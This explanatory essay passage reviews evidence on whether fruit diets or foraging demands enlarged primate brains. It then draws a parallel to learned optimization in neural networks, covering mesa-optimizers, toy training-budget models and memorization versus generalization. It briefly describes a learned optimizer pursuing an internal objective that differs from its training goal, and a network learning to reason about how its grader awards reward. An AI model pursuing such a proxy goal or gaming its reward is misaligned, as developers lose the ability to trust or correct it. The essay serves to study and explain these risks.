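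The choice of other variables can also change the result. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) showed this by running every possible combination of six predictors on data from 40 species. The predictors were fruit in the diet, male group size, female group size, age at maturity, lifespan and behavioural innovation. This gave 63 models, with each predictor appearing in 32 of them. For each of two predictors, the table shows how many of its 32 models had a significant effect of that predictor.

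| Predictor | Models of whole-brain size | Models of neocortex size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Female group size | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Wartel and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not favour any one hypothesis. However, their results for fruit and whole-brain size are more consistent than the paper's title suggests, because even the six non-significant results had *p* values no higher than 0.061. Whether their results favour fruit or group size depends mainly on which part of the brain is measured. But the link with fruit was less robust when they reanalysed the 2017 study by DeCasien and colleagues. With updated figures for diet and group size, the effect of diet was no longer significant. With the original figures but different brain measurements, group size was significant and diet was not.

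Dunbar and Shultz attribute most such disputes to conceptual errors, such as mistaking a constraint for a selection pressure. Such errors may explain why researchers interpret the same correlation differently, but they cannot explain why Powell and colleagues got different correlations when they ran the same regression on the same species.

### Carnivores and the parts of the brain

The link between diet and brain size in primates would be somewhat more convincing if it also held in other mammals. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 primates with 85 carnivores, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. Primate species that ate more kinds of food had larger brains (*p* < 0.01). Carnivore species that did so had, if anything, smaller brains (*p* = 0.05), and none of the best models of their whole-brain size included diet type.

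Chambers and colleagues suggest that pure meat-eaters may explain the reversal, since their diet is very rich in calories but includes only one or two of the food types counted. If so, the carnivore result would fit the energy view better than the idea that a varied diet requires intelligence. But this result is borderline, and the only clear predictor of whole-brain size in carnivores was the number of young per year, which was lower in larger-brained species. Carnivores with larger home ranges had a larger cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement and perhaps spatial memory. This finding came from 38 species and was significant in one of the best models but not in another (*p* = 0.08).

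Among the primates, Chambers and colleagues also found that fruit-eaters had a smaller neocortex than leaf-eaters, the reverse of the usual result for whole brains. They meant to correct for the size of the rest of the brain, but the published models of the neocortex list no term for it, or for body mass. If they did not correct for size, leaf-eaters may have had a larger neocortex partly because they were larger animals. Still, the result resembles Shultz and Dunbar's path analysis, in which a larger neocortex went with less fruit, and it is at least compatible with the 32 models above, in none of which fruit predicted neocortex size. Many studies of the neocortex rely on the same measurements from 1981, so the three findings may not be independent.

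No newer analysis has settled whether fruit enlarged brains or leaves shrank them. Dunbar's 2026 reanalysis found a positive correlation between fruit-eating and brain size, but it compared pairs of living species, so it cannot show which species' brain size changed.

Powell and colleagues conclude that the instability of these results casts doubt on attempts to infer selection for cognition from correlations with brain size. For variables that are prone to measurement error or vary widely within a species, they recommend careful attention to data quality, tests across datasets, or methods that allow for uncertainty in each species' average. Better field data would solve only part of the problem, because differences between brain regions can partly cancel out in the size of the whole brain. For example, species active by day tend to have larger visual regions and smaller olfactory ones than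 species active at night. A change of diet could likewise enlarge one region and shrink another. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026) warn that brain size is also tied to running the body, processing sensory information and controlling movement, so even its correlation with performance in cognitive tests may be spurious. Healy and Rowe's *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* (2007) had reviewed the same kind of evidence and called for experiments to test it.

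## Whether the extra brain tissue is used to find food

If the difficulty of finding food selected for larger brains, larger-brained animals should be better at finding it, and the brain regions used to find it should have grown most. The first prediction went untested for decades, largely because researchers didn't know where all the fruit in a rainforest was and so couldn't measure how efficiently animals found it.

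### Four fruit-eaters and one kind of tree

Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, avoided this problem by working on Barro Colorado Island, where Milton had watched howlers and spider monkeys. For about three months a year, most of the ripe fruit there comes from one species of giant tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. Other fruit is scarce just before its season, so the island's fruit-eaters depend on it heavily. The tree has bright purple flowers, so the team could map nearly every *Dipteryx* that would later bear fruit by flying drones over the island at flowering time.

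The team then put tracking collars on four species. Two were monkeys, the white-faced capuchin and the spider monkey. The other two, the kinkajou and the white-nosed coati, belong to the raccoon family and have smaller brains. The analysis covered 42 animals over two fruiting seasons: 8 capuchins, 8 spider monkeys, 11 kinkajous and 15 coatis. Each collar recorded the animal's position every four minutes and its movements every minute, which let the team tell activity from rest. They ignored visits shorter than a minute, because an animal could hardly climb in and eat a fruit in that time. For each day they calculated

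$$\text{path efficiency} = \frac{\text{active time in Dipteryx trees}}{\text{distance travelled}}$$

Active time stands in for feeding time. If larger brains help animals plan routes between fruit trees, the two monkeys should score higher.

The table gives the species averages. The last column divides average active time by average distance, so it can differ from the statistic the team analysed, which was a separate ratio for each animal on each day.

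| Species | Brain (grams) | Actual ÷ expected brain mass | Active time in trees (minutes a day) | Distance (metres a day) | Minutes per 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-faced capuchin | 70 | 4.16 | 83 | 3,505 | 2.4 |
| Spider monkey | 105 | 2.93 | 119 | 3,065 | 3.9 |
| Kinkajou | 33 | 1.87 | 76 | 2,921 | 2.6 |
| White-nosed coati | 44 | 1.16 | 138 | 3,503 | 3.9 |

The monkeys were not significantly more efficient than the other two species. The capuchin, which has the largest brain relative to its body size, has the lowest figure in the last column. The coati has the smallest relative brain size and does as well as the spider monkey. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that the result "refutes a key assumption of the fruit-diet hypothesis".

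The animals may have travelled some of the distance to look for other fruit, so the researchers retraced 39 routes on foot within three days and searched wherever an animal had lingered. *Dipteryx* made up between 76 percent (for kinkajous) and 99 percent (for coatis) of the fruit patches they found. Dividing the figures in the last column by these shares gives 4.6 for spider monkeys, 4.0 for coatis, 3.4 for kinkajous and 3.0 for capuchins, so the monkeys are still not separated from the other species. The team's own analysis gave the same answer with or without this correction.

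None of the four species wandered at random. They visited an average of between 4 and 12 *Dipteryx* trees a day, whereas simulated random walks reached fewer than one.

### What the score leaves out

Hirsch and colleagues doubt that fruit was so plentiful that no animal needed a good route, because all four species did far better than chance and were more efficient in the first two and four hours of their day, when they were hungriest. The monkeys had no advantage in those hours either, which also counters the suggestion that clever animals fill up quickly and then play or rest for the remainder of the day. Their argument about plentiful fruit is good, but even if an efficient route was worth finding, finding one could still be too easy to separate good planners from very good ones.

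Differences in eating speed are harder to dismiss, because slower eaters get higher scores. Suppose two animals each walk 3 kilometres and eat 60 fruits, one in an hour and the other in two. The first scores 2 minutes per 100 metres and the second scores 4, though both found the same amount of food over the same distance. The team acknowledges that some species may eat more fruit per minute, and that monkeys may get more nutrition from each fruit by fermenting its fibre. Either could lower the monkeys' scores. The team answers that all four species still have to solve the same spatial puzzle. That is true, but the score also partly measures how fast they eat and how much fruit they need.

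Capuchins also probably use more energy per metre of travel than coatis, because they climb and leap while coatis walk on the ground. But that gives capuchins more reason to keep their routes short, so it does not explain their low score. Insects might explain it, since capuchins hunt them all year, as coatis do, and the correction for other foods covered only fruit.

Finding food may also have been a different task for each species. Spider monkeys ranged over 770 hectares on average and kinkajous over 30. If trees were equally dense in both areas, a spider monkey would have about 25 times as many to remember. Some of the team's models included the density of trees in each animal's range, but density alone doesn't give the total number of trees. If a spider monkey needs a larger brain to do as well in its range as a kinkajou does in a much smaller one, the foraging cognition hypothesis would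 predict equal scores. However, Hirsch and colleagues point out that spider monkeys and capuchins live longer and in groups, so they should have had more chance to learn where the trees are.

A more basic limitation is that the study depended on the *Dipteryx* season, when finding food involves much less of the difficulty that Milton's argument is based on. An animal then mainly has to know where one kind of tree stands, not which of many kinds will be ripe, and when. Larger brains might help with timing instead. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that preliminary analyses of their data did not support this idea, but that it needs more detailed study.

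The test also leaves out extractive foraging. Of the four species, only capuchins regularly forage this way and use tools in the wild, and they have the largest brains for their size. Extractive foraging would also fit with which parts of the brain have grown. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* notes that large areas of the neocortex and cerebellum control visually guided movement, and that the joint expansion of these two structures explains much of the variation in brain size among primates.

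"Refutes" is therefore too strong. Although the study included 42 animals, it makes only one comparison, between monkeys and the raccoon family, and these two lineages differ in much besides brain size. It is still the most direct evidence available on whether larger-brained animals take better routes to fruit, and it found no sign that they do. Similarly, earlier work by Charles Janson, which the team cites, suggested that capuchins followed simple rules that produced fairly efficient routes without much planning.

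### Macaques, capuchins and 36 boxes

An experiment with captive monkeys seems at first to give the opposite result. In *Where and what?*, Trapanese, Robira and colleagues (2019) tested 14 monkeys of three species in wooded enclosures near Strasbourg. Of the three species, Tonkean macaques (five monkeys) eat the most fruit, long-tailed macaques (three) have a more mixed diet, and tufted capuchins (six) eat more insects.

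The researchers fixed 36 wooden boxes to trees and created artificial fruit seasons. Each box only ever held one kind of fruit, which was available one week in four over 16 weeks. In the weeks analysed, six of the boxes with fruit stood close together and six stood 15 to 18 metres apart. Dense vegetation hid the boxes from one another. Fruit peel scattered on the ground showed which fruit was in season and kept the monkeys from finding the right boxes by smell. An experimenter unlocked a box by remote control only when the monkey being tested touched it, so other members of the group could not take the food.

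The capuchins went to empty boxes about five times as often as the Tonkean macaques, with the long-tailed macaques in between. In trials that began with a monkey emptying all six clustered boxes, Tonkean macaques went on to at least three of the scattered boxes with fruit 83 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for capuchins and 46 percent for long-tailed macaques. Neither of the lower two rates was distinguishable from chance.

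The species that eats the most fruit made the fewest mistakes, as the foraging cognition hypothesis predicts. But the number of animals was small, and Trapanese and colleagues call any generalisation to whole species tentative. The two macaque species are also close relatives, so their contrast with capuchins could reflect ancestry as much as diet. The experimenters also pretended to fill some boxes, to avoid giving away which ones held fruit, but they used six of these decoys for the Tonkean macaques and twelve for the other two species. This may have made it easier for the Tonkean macaques to work out where the fruit was.

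The experiment also compared species by how much fruit they eat, not by brain size. Tufted capuchins are known for their cognitive ability, yet they made the most errors. Trapanese and colleagues doubt that the capuchins lack spatial memory, since they too exploited the clustered boxes. An animal that hunts insects may benefit from rechecking places that were empty last time, because its prey moves. If that explains the errors, a monkey's diet shapes how it searches, and a more accurate search does not require a larger brain. This is compatible with the result from Panama, where capuchins also scored lowest.

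### The regions that grow with diet

The second prediction is that if remembering where fruit trees are drove brain growth, fruit-eaters should have a larger hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, than leaf-eaters with otherwise similar brains.

Data on 33 brain regions, each measured in 17 to 58 primate species, suggest that richer diets are linked more to better senses than to better spatial memory. With the size of the rest of the brain held constant, species on richer diets tend to have a larger primary visual cortex if they are active by day, and larger olfactory bulbs, which process smell, if they are active at night. Fruit-eaters also have a larger insula, a region involved in taste, than omnivores. The hippocampus and neighbouring regions, which are involved in spatial memory, tend to be larger in species on poorer diets. These regions tend to be smallest in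 omnivores, and do not clearly differ in size between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters. Some of the leaf-eaters that contribute to the link with poorer diets, such as the indri of Madagascar, pick out young leaves and flowers, which are small and scattered.

A cognitive explanation is compatible with this if the hard part of eating fruit is judging whether it is ripe rather than remembering where it is. Judging ripeness takes colour vision by day and a good sense of smell at night. The same data link richer diets to a larger neocortex, about half of which is used for vision in primates. That conflicts with the analyses in the previous section that found no link, or a negative one, between fruit and neocortex size, so the evidence for the sensory explanation is also disputed.

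*Primate hippocampus size and organization are predicted by sociality but not diet* (Todorov, Weisbecker and colleagues, 2019) used measurements of the hippocampus and its parts from 43 primate species. The main models, which included home range, the share of fruit in the diet and group size together, covered only 20 to 30 of these species. The share of fruit did not predict the size of any part. Home range predicted the size of two parts, CA1 and the subiculum, both of which help to represent an animal's location. Group size predicted the size of the whole hippocampus and most of its parts, including CA2, which is involved in recognising other individuals.

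The result for home range is the best evidence from individual brain regions that ranging widely selects for spatial memory. But animals have reasons other than fruit to range widely, and fruit itself had no detectable effect. Todorov and colleagues suggest that diet may mainly support the brain's energy needs in general. They also found that the hippocampus grows more slowly than the neocortex as brains get larger, and that the neocortex may have taken over some spatial tasks. If so, measuring only the hippocampus would miss part of the effect of foraging on a monkey's brain.

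### Relative or absolute size

These analyses test whether a region is large relative to the rest of the brain. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, argue that this can mislead, because adding neurons around a group of neurons does not make that group work less well. Suppose one species has 5 grams of tissue for processing spatial information in a 50-gram brain, and another has 8 grams in a 100-gram brain. The second has more of this tissue, even though it makes up a smaller share of the brain (8 percent rather than 10). The hippocampus takes up a much larger fraction of a rodent's brain than of a primate's, but there is no sign that rodents have better spatial memory.

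Bouret and colleagues therefore used absolute volumes. From brain scans of 16 primate species, including humans, they measured two regions at the front of the brain: the frontal pole, which is involved in monitoring one's own thinking, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in working memory and planning. Both were larger in species that travel farther each day, after allowing for body mass and population density. The standardised effects of daily travel were 0.36 and 0.35.

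The whole brain showed the same relationship, with an effect of 0.42. When the researchers added whole-brain size to the models for the two regions, the effect of travel disappeared. Species that travel farther therefore have more planning tissue, but only as much more as expected from their larger brains. Because the size of each region had a correlation of 0.99 with whole-brain size, a sample of 16 species could hardly have revealed an effect specific to those regions.

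Daily travel is also an ambiguous measure. Bouret and colleagues treat a long daily journey as a sign that foraging is difficult, whereas in the Panama study a longer journey for the same feeding time counts as poor foraging. A species might travel far because its food is scattered, it needs a lot of food, or it takes inefficient routes.

Experience complicates both kinds of measurement. According to *Adding the neuro to cognition*, the hippocampus of food-storing birds grows as they store food. If the same happens in monkeys, individuals that range widely might have a larger hippocampus partly because they use it more, and a correlation across species would overstate how much of the difference between species evolved.

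### Why energy does not pick out a region

Energy from fruit can support any part of the brain, so the energy explanation by itself does not predict which part will grow. In the simple model used earlier, halving *p*, the fitness lost per gram of brain, doubled the size of every region, but only because the model assumed that the benefit of extra tissue diminishes in the same way in every region. If it diminishes differently across regions, they will grow by different amounts even when the demands on them stay the same.

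Suppose the benefit of visual tissue tails off slowly and that of spatial tissue quickly. For *v* grams of visual tissue and *s* grams of spatial tissue, let fitness be

$$W = 8\sqrt{v} - \frac{100}{s} - p\,(v + s)$$

The best sizes are then

$$v^* = \left(\frac{4}{p}\right)^2, \qquad s^* = \sqrt{\frac{100}{p}}$$

With *p* at 1, the best brain has 16 grams of visual tissue and 10 grams of spatial tissue. Halving *p* quadruples the visual tissue to 64 grams and increases the spatial tissue by 41 percent to 14.1 grams, even though seeing and remembering are exactly as useful as before. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a larger visual cortex in fruit-eaters does not prove that fruit made vision more useful. Even under the energy explanation, predicting which regions will grow requires knowing how useful each region is, and that requires a theory of what animals use their brains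 for.

Selection can enlarge one brain region by itself. In the guppy experiments described earlier, researchers bred for whole-brain size, and the larger-brained lines had smaller guts. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* concerns later lines bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Researchers have found no reduction in gut size or number of offspring in those lines, and the fish do better in several cognitive tests. The breeders chose which region to enlarge, whereas in the wild that would have to depend on some difference in what the regions contribute to survival or reproduction.

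### What follows for the two explanations

The negative result from Panama counts most against Milton's claim that a better memory for places shortens the trip to food. It also weakens the feedback loop in which a larger brain helps an animal find the extra fruit needed to support that brain. If larger-brained species reach fruit no more efficiently, the extra energy each gram of brain brings in (*r* in the earlier model) is close to zero for route-finding. It could still be well above zero for timing or opening food.

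The result also does not rule out selection for better routes within a species. Selection acts on differences between individuals, and a capuchin with a better memory might raise more young than other capuchins even if coatis find fruit just as well by other means. The study was not designed to compare larger- and smaller-brained members of one species.

The energy explanation makes no prediction about routes, so the route findings support it only by weakening the rival explanation. The kinkajou and the coati also pose a problem for it. They ate the same rich fruit as the monkeys, yet their brains are less than half the weight of a spider monkey's and are smaller relative to body size than those of either monkey. Their ancestry, or their diets over the rest of the year, might explain this. But if fruit supplies the energy for a larger brain, something else must explain why the monkeys used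 it that way and the kinkajou and coati did not. Group life is one possibility. Hirsch and colleagues mention it alongside timing and extraction, but their data do not favour any of the three.

Supporting the energy explanation requires measurements of energy. Chávez (2026) makes this point in *Dietary models of primate brain evolution omit the gut microbiome* about the 2017 analysis by DeCasien and colleagues, which recorded what each species eats but not how much energy and which nutrients it obtains from its food. The energy and nutrients a species obtains depend partly on its gut microbes, so two species with the same share of fruit in their diets could have different amounts of energy available for their brains. Animals also pass on these microbes through social contact, so living in a group could affect the energy supply as well as the demands on the brain.

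## Model capacity and task demands as causes of learned optimization

The question about fruit and brains has a parallel in machine learning. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes these numbers in small steps to improve the network's scores on its training tasks. Some trained networks seem to plan ahead or learn from examples, although nobody programmed them to. They may do so because they are large enough to represent such a procedure (an enabling condition) or because their training tasks favoured it (a selection pressure).

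A network's model capacity is the range of computations it can represent. Capacity depends on the network's size, its depth (the number of layers of computation the input passes through), and its working memory.

### What a learned optimizer is

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual training process, is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter values, and they call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

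A chess network, for example, could store many rules of thumb about which move suits which position, or it could work out where several moves lead and pick the one that scores best on its own measure of a good position. Only the second network is a learned optimizer, even if both play equally well. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap. Its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle, and the cap does this very reliably, but it runs no search itself.

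They are interested in the distinction for safety reasons, because a learned optimizer's internal objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may search for red things instead, and nobody will notice the difference until the network encounters doors of another color.

The best-known candidate for learned optimization is in-context learning. A language model often does better at a task after seeing a few examples in its input, even though its parameters stay the same. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes two theories of how this works. In one, the network matches its input to patterns it stored during training. In the other, it runs a learning algorithm, which would make it a learned optimizer. Transformers,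 the type of network behind most language models, can approximate gradient descent on simple statistical problems. When Anwar and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether training on ordinary text leads them to do so.

### What the tasks contribute

Hubinger and colleagues separate conditions that depend on the task from those that depend on the base optimizer and the network. The first task condition is that search must help. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network gains nothing by searching. Chess has too many positions for anyone to prepare a good answer to each in advance. Searching lets a network find a good move for just the current position, instead of relying on rules fixed during training that have to work for every position that might come up.

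The other task condition is that a good policy must be long when written out in full but short when described as a procedure. A list of every turn through a very large maze is long, while an algorithm that finds a path through any maze can be short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general algorithm even when the training data contain only one maze. Randomly assigned labels have no structure, so no procedure can describe them more briefly than a full list.

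A diverse set of tasks strengthens both conditions. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), for example, simple networks developed implicit planning while learning to forage in varied simulated worlds.

### A toy model of the training budget

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show why diversity matters. The base optimizer has a total optimization power of *P* bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. *P* is roughly proportional to the number of training steps and is distinct from the number of parameters.

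Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of instance and each needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer spends *x* bits on making the network able to search, which gives the network *f*(*x*) bits of search on every instance it meets. The remaining *P* − *x* bits go into tuning the network for particular kinds of instance, so each kind gets only a share. The total applied to each instance is

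$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le P$$

and it is highest where

$$f'(x^*) = \frac{1}{N}$$

Hubinger and colleagues write the model in an equivalent, inverted form, where *x* is the search obtained and *f*(*x*) is the amount of optimization required to obtain it, so their condition is *f*′(*x*\*) = *N*.

*P* no longer appears in the condition, so how much the base optimizer should devote to search depends on how varied the tasks are, unless the budget is smaller than that amount. For example, if *f*(*x*) = 2√*x*, then *x*\* = *N*². This function and the numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of any network.

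| Kinds of instance (*N*) | Budget (*P*) | Spent on search (*x*) | Spent on tuning | Total per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 | 31 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 9.0 |

With three kinds of instance, the best amount to use for search is 9 bits. A budget of 4 bits is too small for that, so all of it goes to search. A budget of 20 bits leaves 11 over, and doubling it to 40 adds nothing to search. Like the energy cap in the earlier model of brains, the budget matters only when it is too low. Adding a fourth kind of instance raises the best amount for search from 9 bits to 16.

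Because of the square root, the first few bits put into search achieve a lot, so some search is worthwhile in this version even when *N* is 1. That is unrealistic, because a search algorithm may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Suppose the first 5 bits achieve nothing, so that *f*(*x*) = 2√(*x* − 5) above 5 and zero below. With two kinds of instance, search is then not worthwhile at any budget. With three kinds, it becomes worthwhile once the budget passes 6 bits. Under this assumption, a learned optimizer needs both varied tasks and enough training.

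Hubinger and colleagues mention model capacity only in a footnote, noting that a network's limited computing power must cap the search it can do. In the original example, using 9 bits gives 6 bits of search per instance. A network limited to 4 bits of search would benefit from more capacity, but raising the cap beyond 6 would change nothing.

The model's weakest assumption is that different kinds of instance have nothing in common. If one rule of thumb worked for several kinds, the same amount of tuning would help with more of them, and search would have less of an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

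A more recent toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gets a similar result without a fixed budget. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a network tries things and training strengthens whatever earned reward. The network can reason about how the grader awards reward, which can work in any environment, or learn a separate local skill for each one. If the general strategy works better on average, and practice at it carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do, then adding environments favours it. The rarer the general strategy is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail. The argument for diversity has the same form here, although reasoning about reward is not the same as running a search.

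### What the network and the training process contribute

A network may not learn to search even if search would help with its task. According to *Modeling risks from learned optimization*, this also depends on whether any setting of the network's parameters amounts to a learned optimizer and on how easily training finds such a setting.

Capacity enables learned optimization but does not produce it alone. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a larger space of possible algorithms is more likely to include an optimizer, and that training is then more likely to find it, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so". Depth is one source of capacity. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with 2*L* layers can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent on a small network. Working memory helps in a similar way, because a network that can save intermediate results has longer to finish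 a computation.

The second part is what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so if half a search algorithm performs worse than the rules of thumb it would replace, training may never reach the complete one. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) shows that a model can have room for an algorithm and still not learn it. It proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to run gradient descent if a certain condition holds. Otherwise, the network generally learns something else.

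Training also has inductive biases, meaning that it tends to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A bias towards short descriptions favours learned optimizers, as in the maze example. A penalty on computing time disfavours them, because applying rules prepared during training is quicker than running a search.

### Why a larger model's abilities do not identify the cause

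Larger language models show more of the relevant behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that larger models more often learn from examples that contradict what they have memorized. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found more hidden planning in the larger models of one family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that signs of planning grew with size in three families but also varied with the network's design.

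It is tempting to conclude that size produced these abilities. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and often on harder tasks as well. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for a network's loss, or average error:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{n^{0.46}} + \frac{B}{d^{0.51}}$$

Here *n* is the number of parameters and *d* the amount of training data. Increasing either reduces the loss, so a developer with more computing power should use it to increase both. If the computation needed is proportional to *n* × *d*, the best use of a hundredfold increase is about 11 times the parameters and 9 times the data. Among models trained this way, size and data increase at almost the same rate, much as rich food and difficult foraging tend to occur together in fruit-eaters.

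Capacity and data can also substitute for each other. In the simplified network that Huang and colleagues analyse, each feature has a utility equal to its task's frequency in the data times the feature's weight in that task. The network ends up with the highest-utility features it has room for. Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one 5 percent, and in each task the features have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains.

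The network would learn the rare task if it had room for a fifth feature. It would also learn the task at its current size if the task's share of the data rose from 5 to 6 percent, because the rare task's best feature would then rank above the common task's fourth. Someone who saw only that a newer, larger model could do the rare task would not know whether the added capacity or the change in data was responsible.

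Occasionally the tasks change while the network's size stays about the same. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, and that all the gains came from further training, much of it reinforcement learning. If so, size cannot explain the improvement. But these models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more working memory, so their capacity in the broader sense did change. Better performance is also not evidence that a model searches internally, as the bottle cap example shows.

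### Room to memorize

Spare capacity can also work against learned optimization, because a network with plenty of it can memorize answers. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network with little capacity has to get as much performance as it can out of each parameter, which favours compact procedures.

In another invented example, storing the route through one maze takes 100 bits and storing a general path-finding algorithm takes 2,000. These bits measure description length, unlike the bits in the toy model, which measure optimization power. If the training data contain 30 mazes, storing every route takes 3,000 bits.

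| Capacity | All 30 routes (3,000 bits) | Algorithm (2,000 bits) | Best the network can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 bits | Do not fit | Does not fit | Store 15 routes |
| 2,500 bits | Do not fit | Fits | Run the algorithm |
| 5,000 bits | Fit | Fits | Either |

A network that grows from 1,500 to 2,500 bits becomes large enough for the algorithm, but by 5,000 bits it no longer needs it. The number of mazes matters just as much as the network's size. With 10 mazes, memorizing takes 1,000 bits and is the shorter solution at every network size. With 100 mazes, memorizing takes 10,000 bits, so even the largest network can fit only the algorithm.

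The reply to this argument concerns the last row. A network that can do either may still learn the algorithm, because training tends to favour simpler solutions and the algorithm is 1,000 bits shorter. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, express this as a competition between two strategies. The memorizing strategy treats each new problem as one of the tasks seen in training. The general strategy assumes only that the problem comes from the same broad source as those tasks. The odds in favour of memorizing are given by

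$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorize})}{P(\text{generalize})} = \gamma\,T^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

where *T* is the number of training steps and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training tasks. *K<sub>M</sub>* and *K<sub>G</sub>* are the complexities of the two strategies, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. They fit *α*, *β* and *γ* to the behaviour of trained networks.

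At the start of training, *T* is small and the simpler, general strategy is favored. As training continues, the first term grows, and memorizing can become favored instead. A greater variety of tasks delays this switch because there is more to memorize and less to gain from memorizing it. With enough tasks, the switch may never happen in practice.

The formula also shows how capacity could weaken the reply. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, and that a lower *β* captured the difference. Suppose the memorizing strategy has a complexity of 10,000 and the general one 100. With *β* at 1/2, the bracket in the formula is 100 − 10 = 90. With *β* at 1/4, it is 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, so the general strategy loses most of its initial advantage.

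This seems to conflict with the finding that larger language models are better at setting memorized patterns aside. The maze table suggests how both could be true. Ordinary text contains so many different tasks that even a very large model may not have room to memorize them all, so more capacity would still help it represent general procedures. Fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower set of examples, may leave more capacity spare. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that larger models over-memorized more during fine-tuning, though they generally still did better on test questions. The effect of capacity on learned optimization therefore probably depends on how much of it the tasks leave spare.

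Even when a network learns the general strategy, that strategy need not be a learned optimizer. In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, the network is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Counting the balls of each type is a general strategy because it works for any urn, but it involves no search.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Model capacity can be compared to energy supply, and training tasks to the demands of foraging or group life. This comparison is an interpretation, and results about networks are not evidence about monkeys. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimizer and human brains to learned optimizers, but they call this "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

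The comparison is imperfect because biologists and machine learning researchers are trying to explain different things. Biologists want to know why brain size, which is itself a kind of capacity, increased, while machine learning researchers start with a network of a given capacity and ask how the network uses that capacity. The counterpart of a learned optimizer is therefore an animal that plans, whether or not it has a large brain for its size.

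Developers also normally fix a network's size before training begins. Gradient descent changes the values of the parameters but does not add parameters when more would be useful, whereas natural selection can change a brain's size along with its uses. The closest parallel to the evolution of larger brains is the series of models that a company builds. Each may be larger than the last if the company can afford the computing and expects the tasks to justify the expense, but people make that choice, rather than gradient descent.

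Networks and brains differ even more in upkeep. Unused parameters add to the developer's computing bill, but they do little harm to the network's training score unless training penalizes them, so nothing drives gradient descent to remove them. A standard transformer also does about the same amount of computation for each word whether or not it is running a search. Brain tissue uses energy throughout life, and an animal that grows more than it needs may leave fewer offspring. Idle capacity can therefore persist in a network in a way that the energy explanation rules out for a brain. A commenter on *Physics of RL* asked for a term to account for the effort of learning skills, but that effort is different from lifelong upkeep.

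Evolution and gradient descent also build their products differently. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this favours compact designs such as general search procedures. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, so it lacks that source of pressure towards compactness.

Developers can experiment on networks in ways that field biologists can't with howlers and spider monkeys, by training the same network on different tasks or different-sized networks on the same tasks. They can also examine selection as it happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, whereas biologists have to infer most of the pressures on primate brains from the species that survived.

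## Experiments that vary a network's capacity and its tasks separately

Most experiments that vary a network's size and its training tasks separately measure in-context learning, because it appears even in very small transformers.

### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each example has eight random inputs and a target. The target is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, plus some noise. The transformer reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target before seeing it. All the training tasks come from a fixed set of *M* tasks, so the researchers could vary *M* without changing the network or the amount of training.

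Regression has the advantage that anyone can calculate the best possible predictions. If the *M* training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best method is to recall all of them, give each a share according to how well it fits the examples so far, and average:

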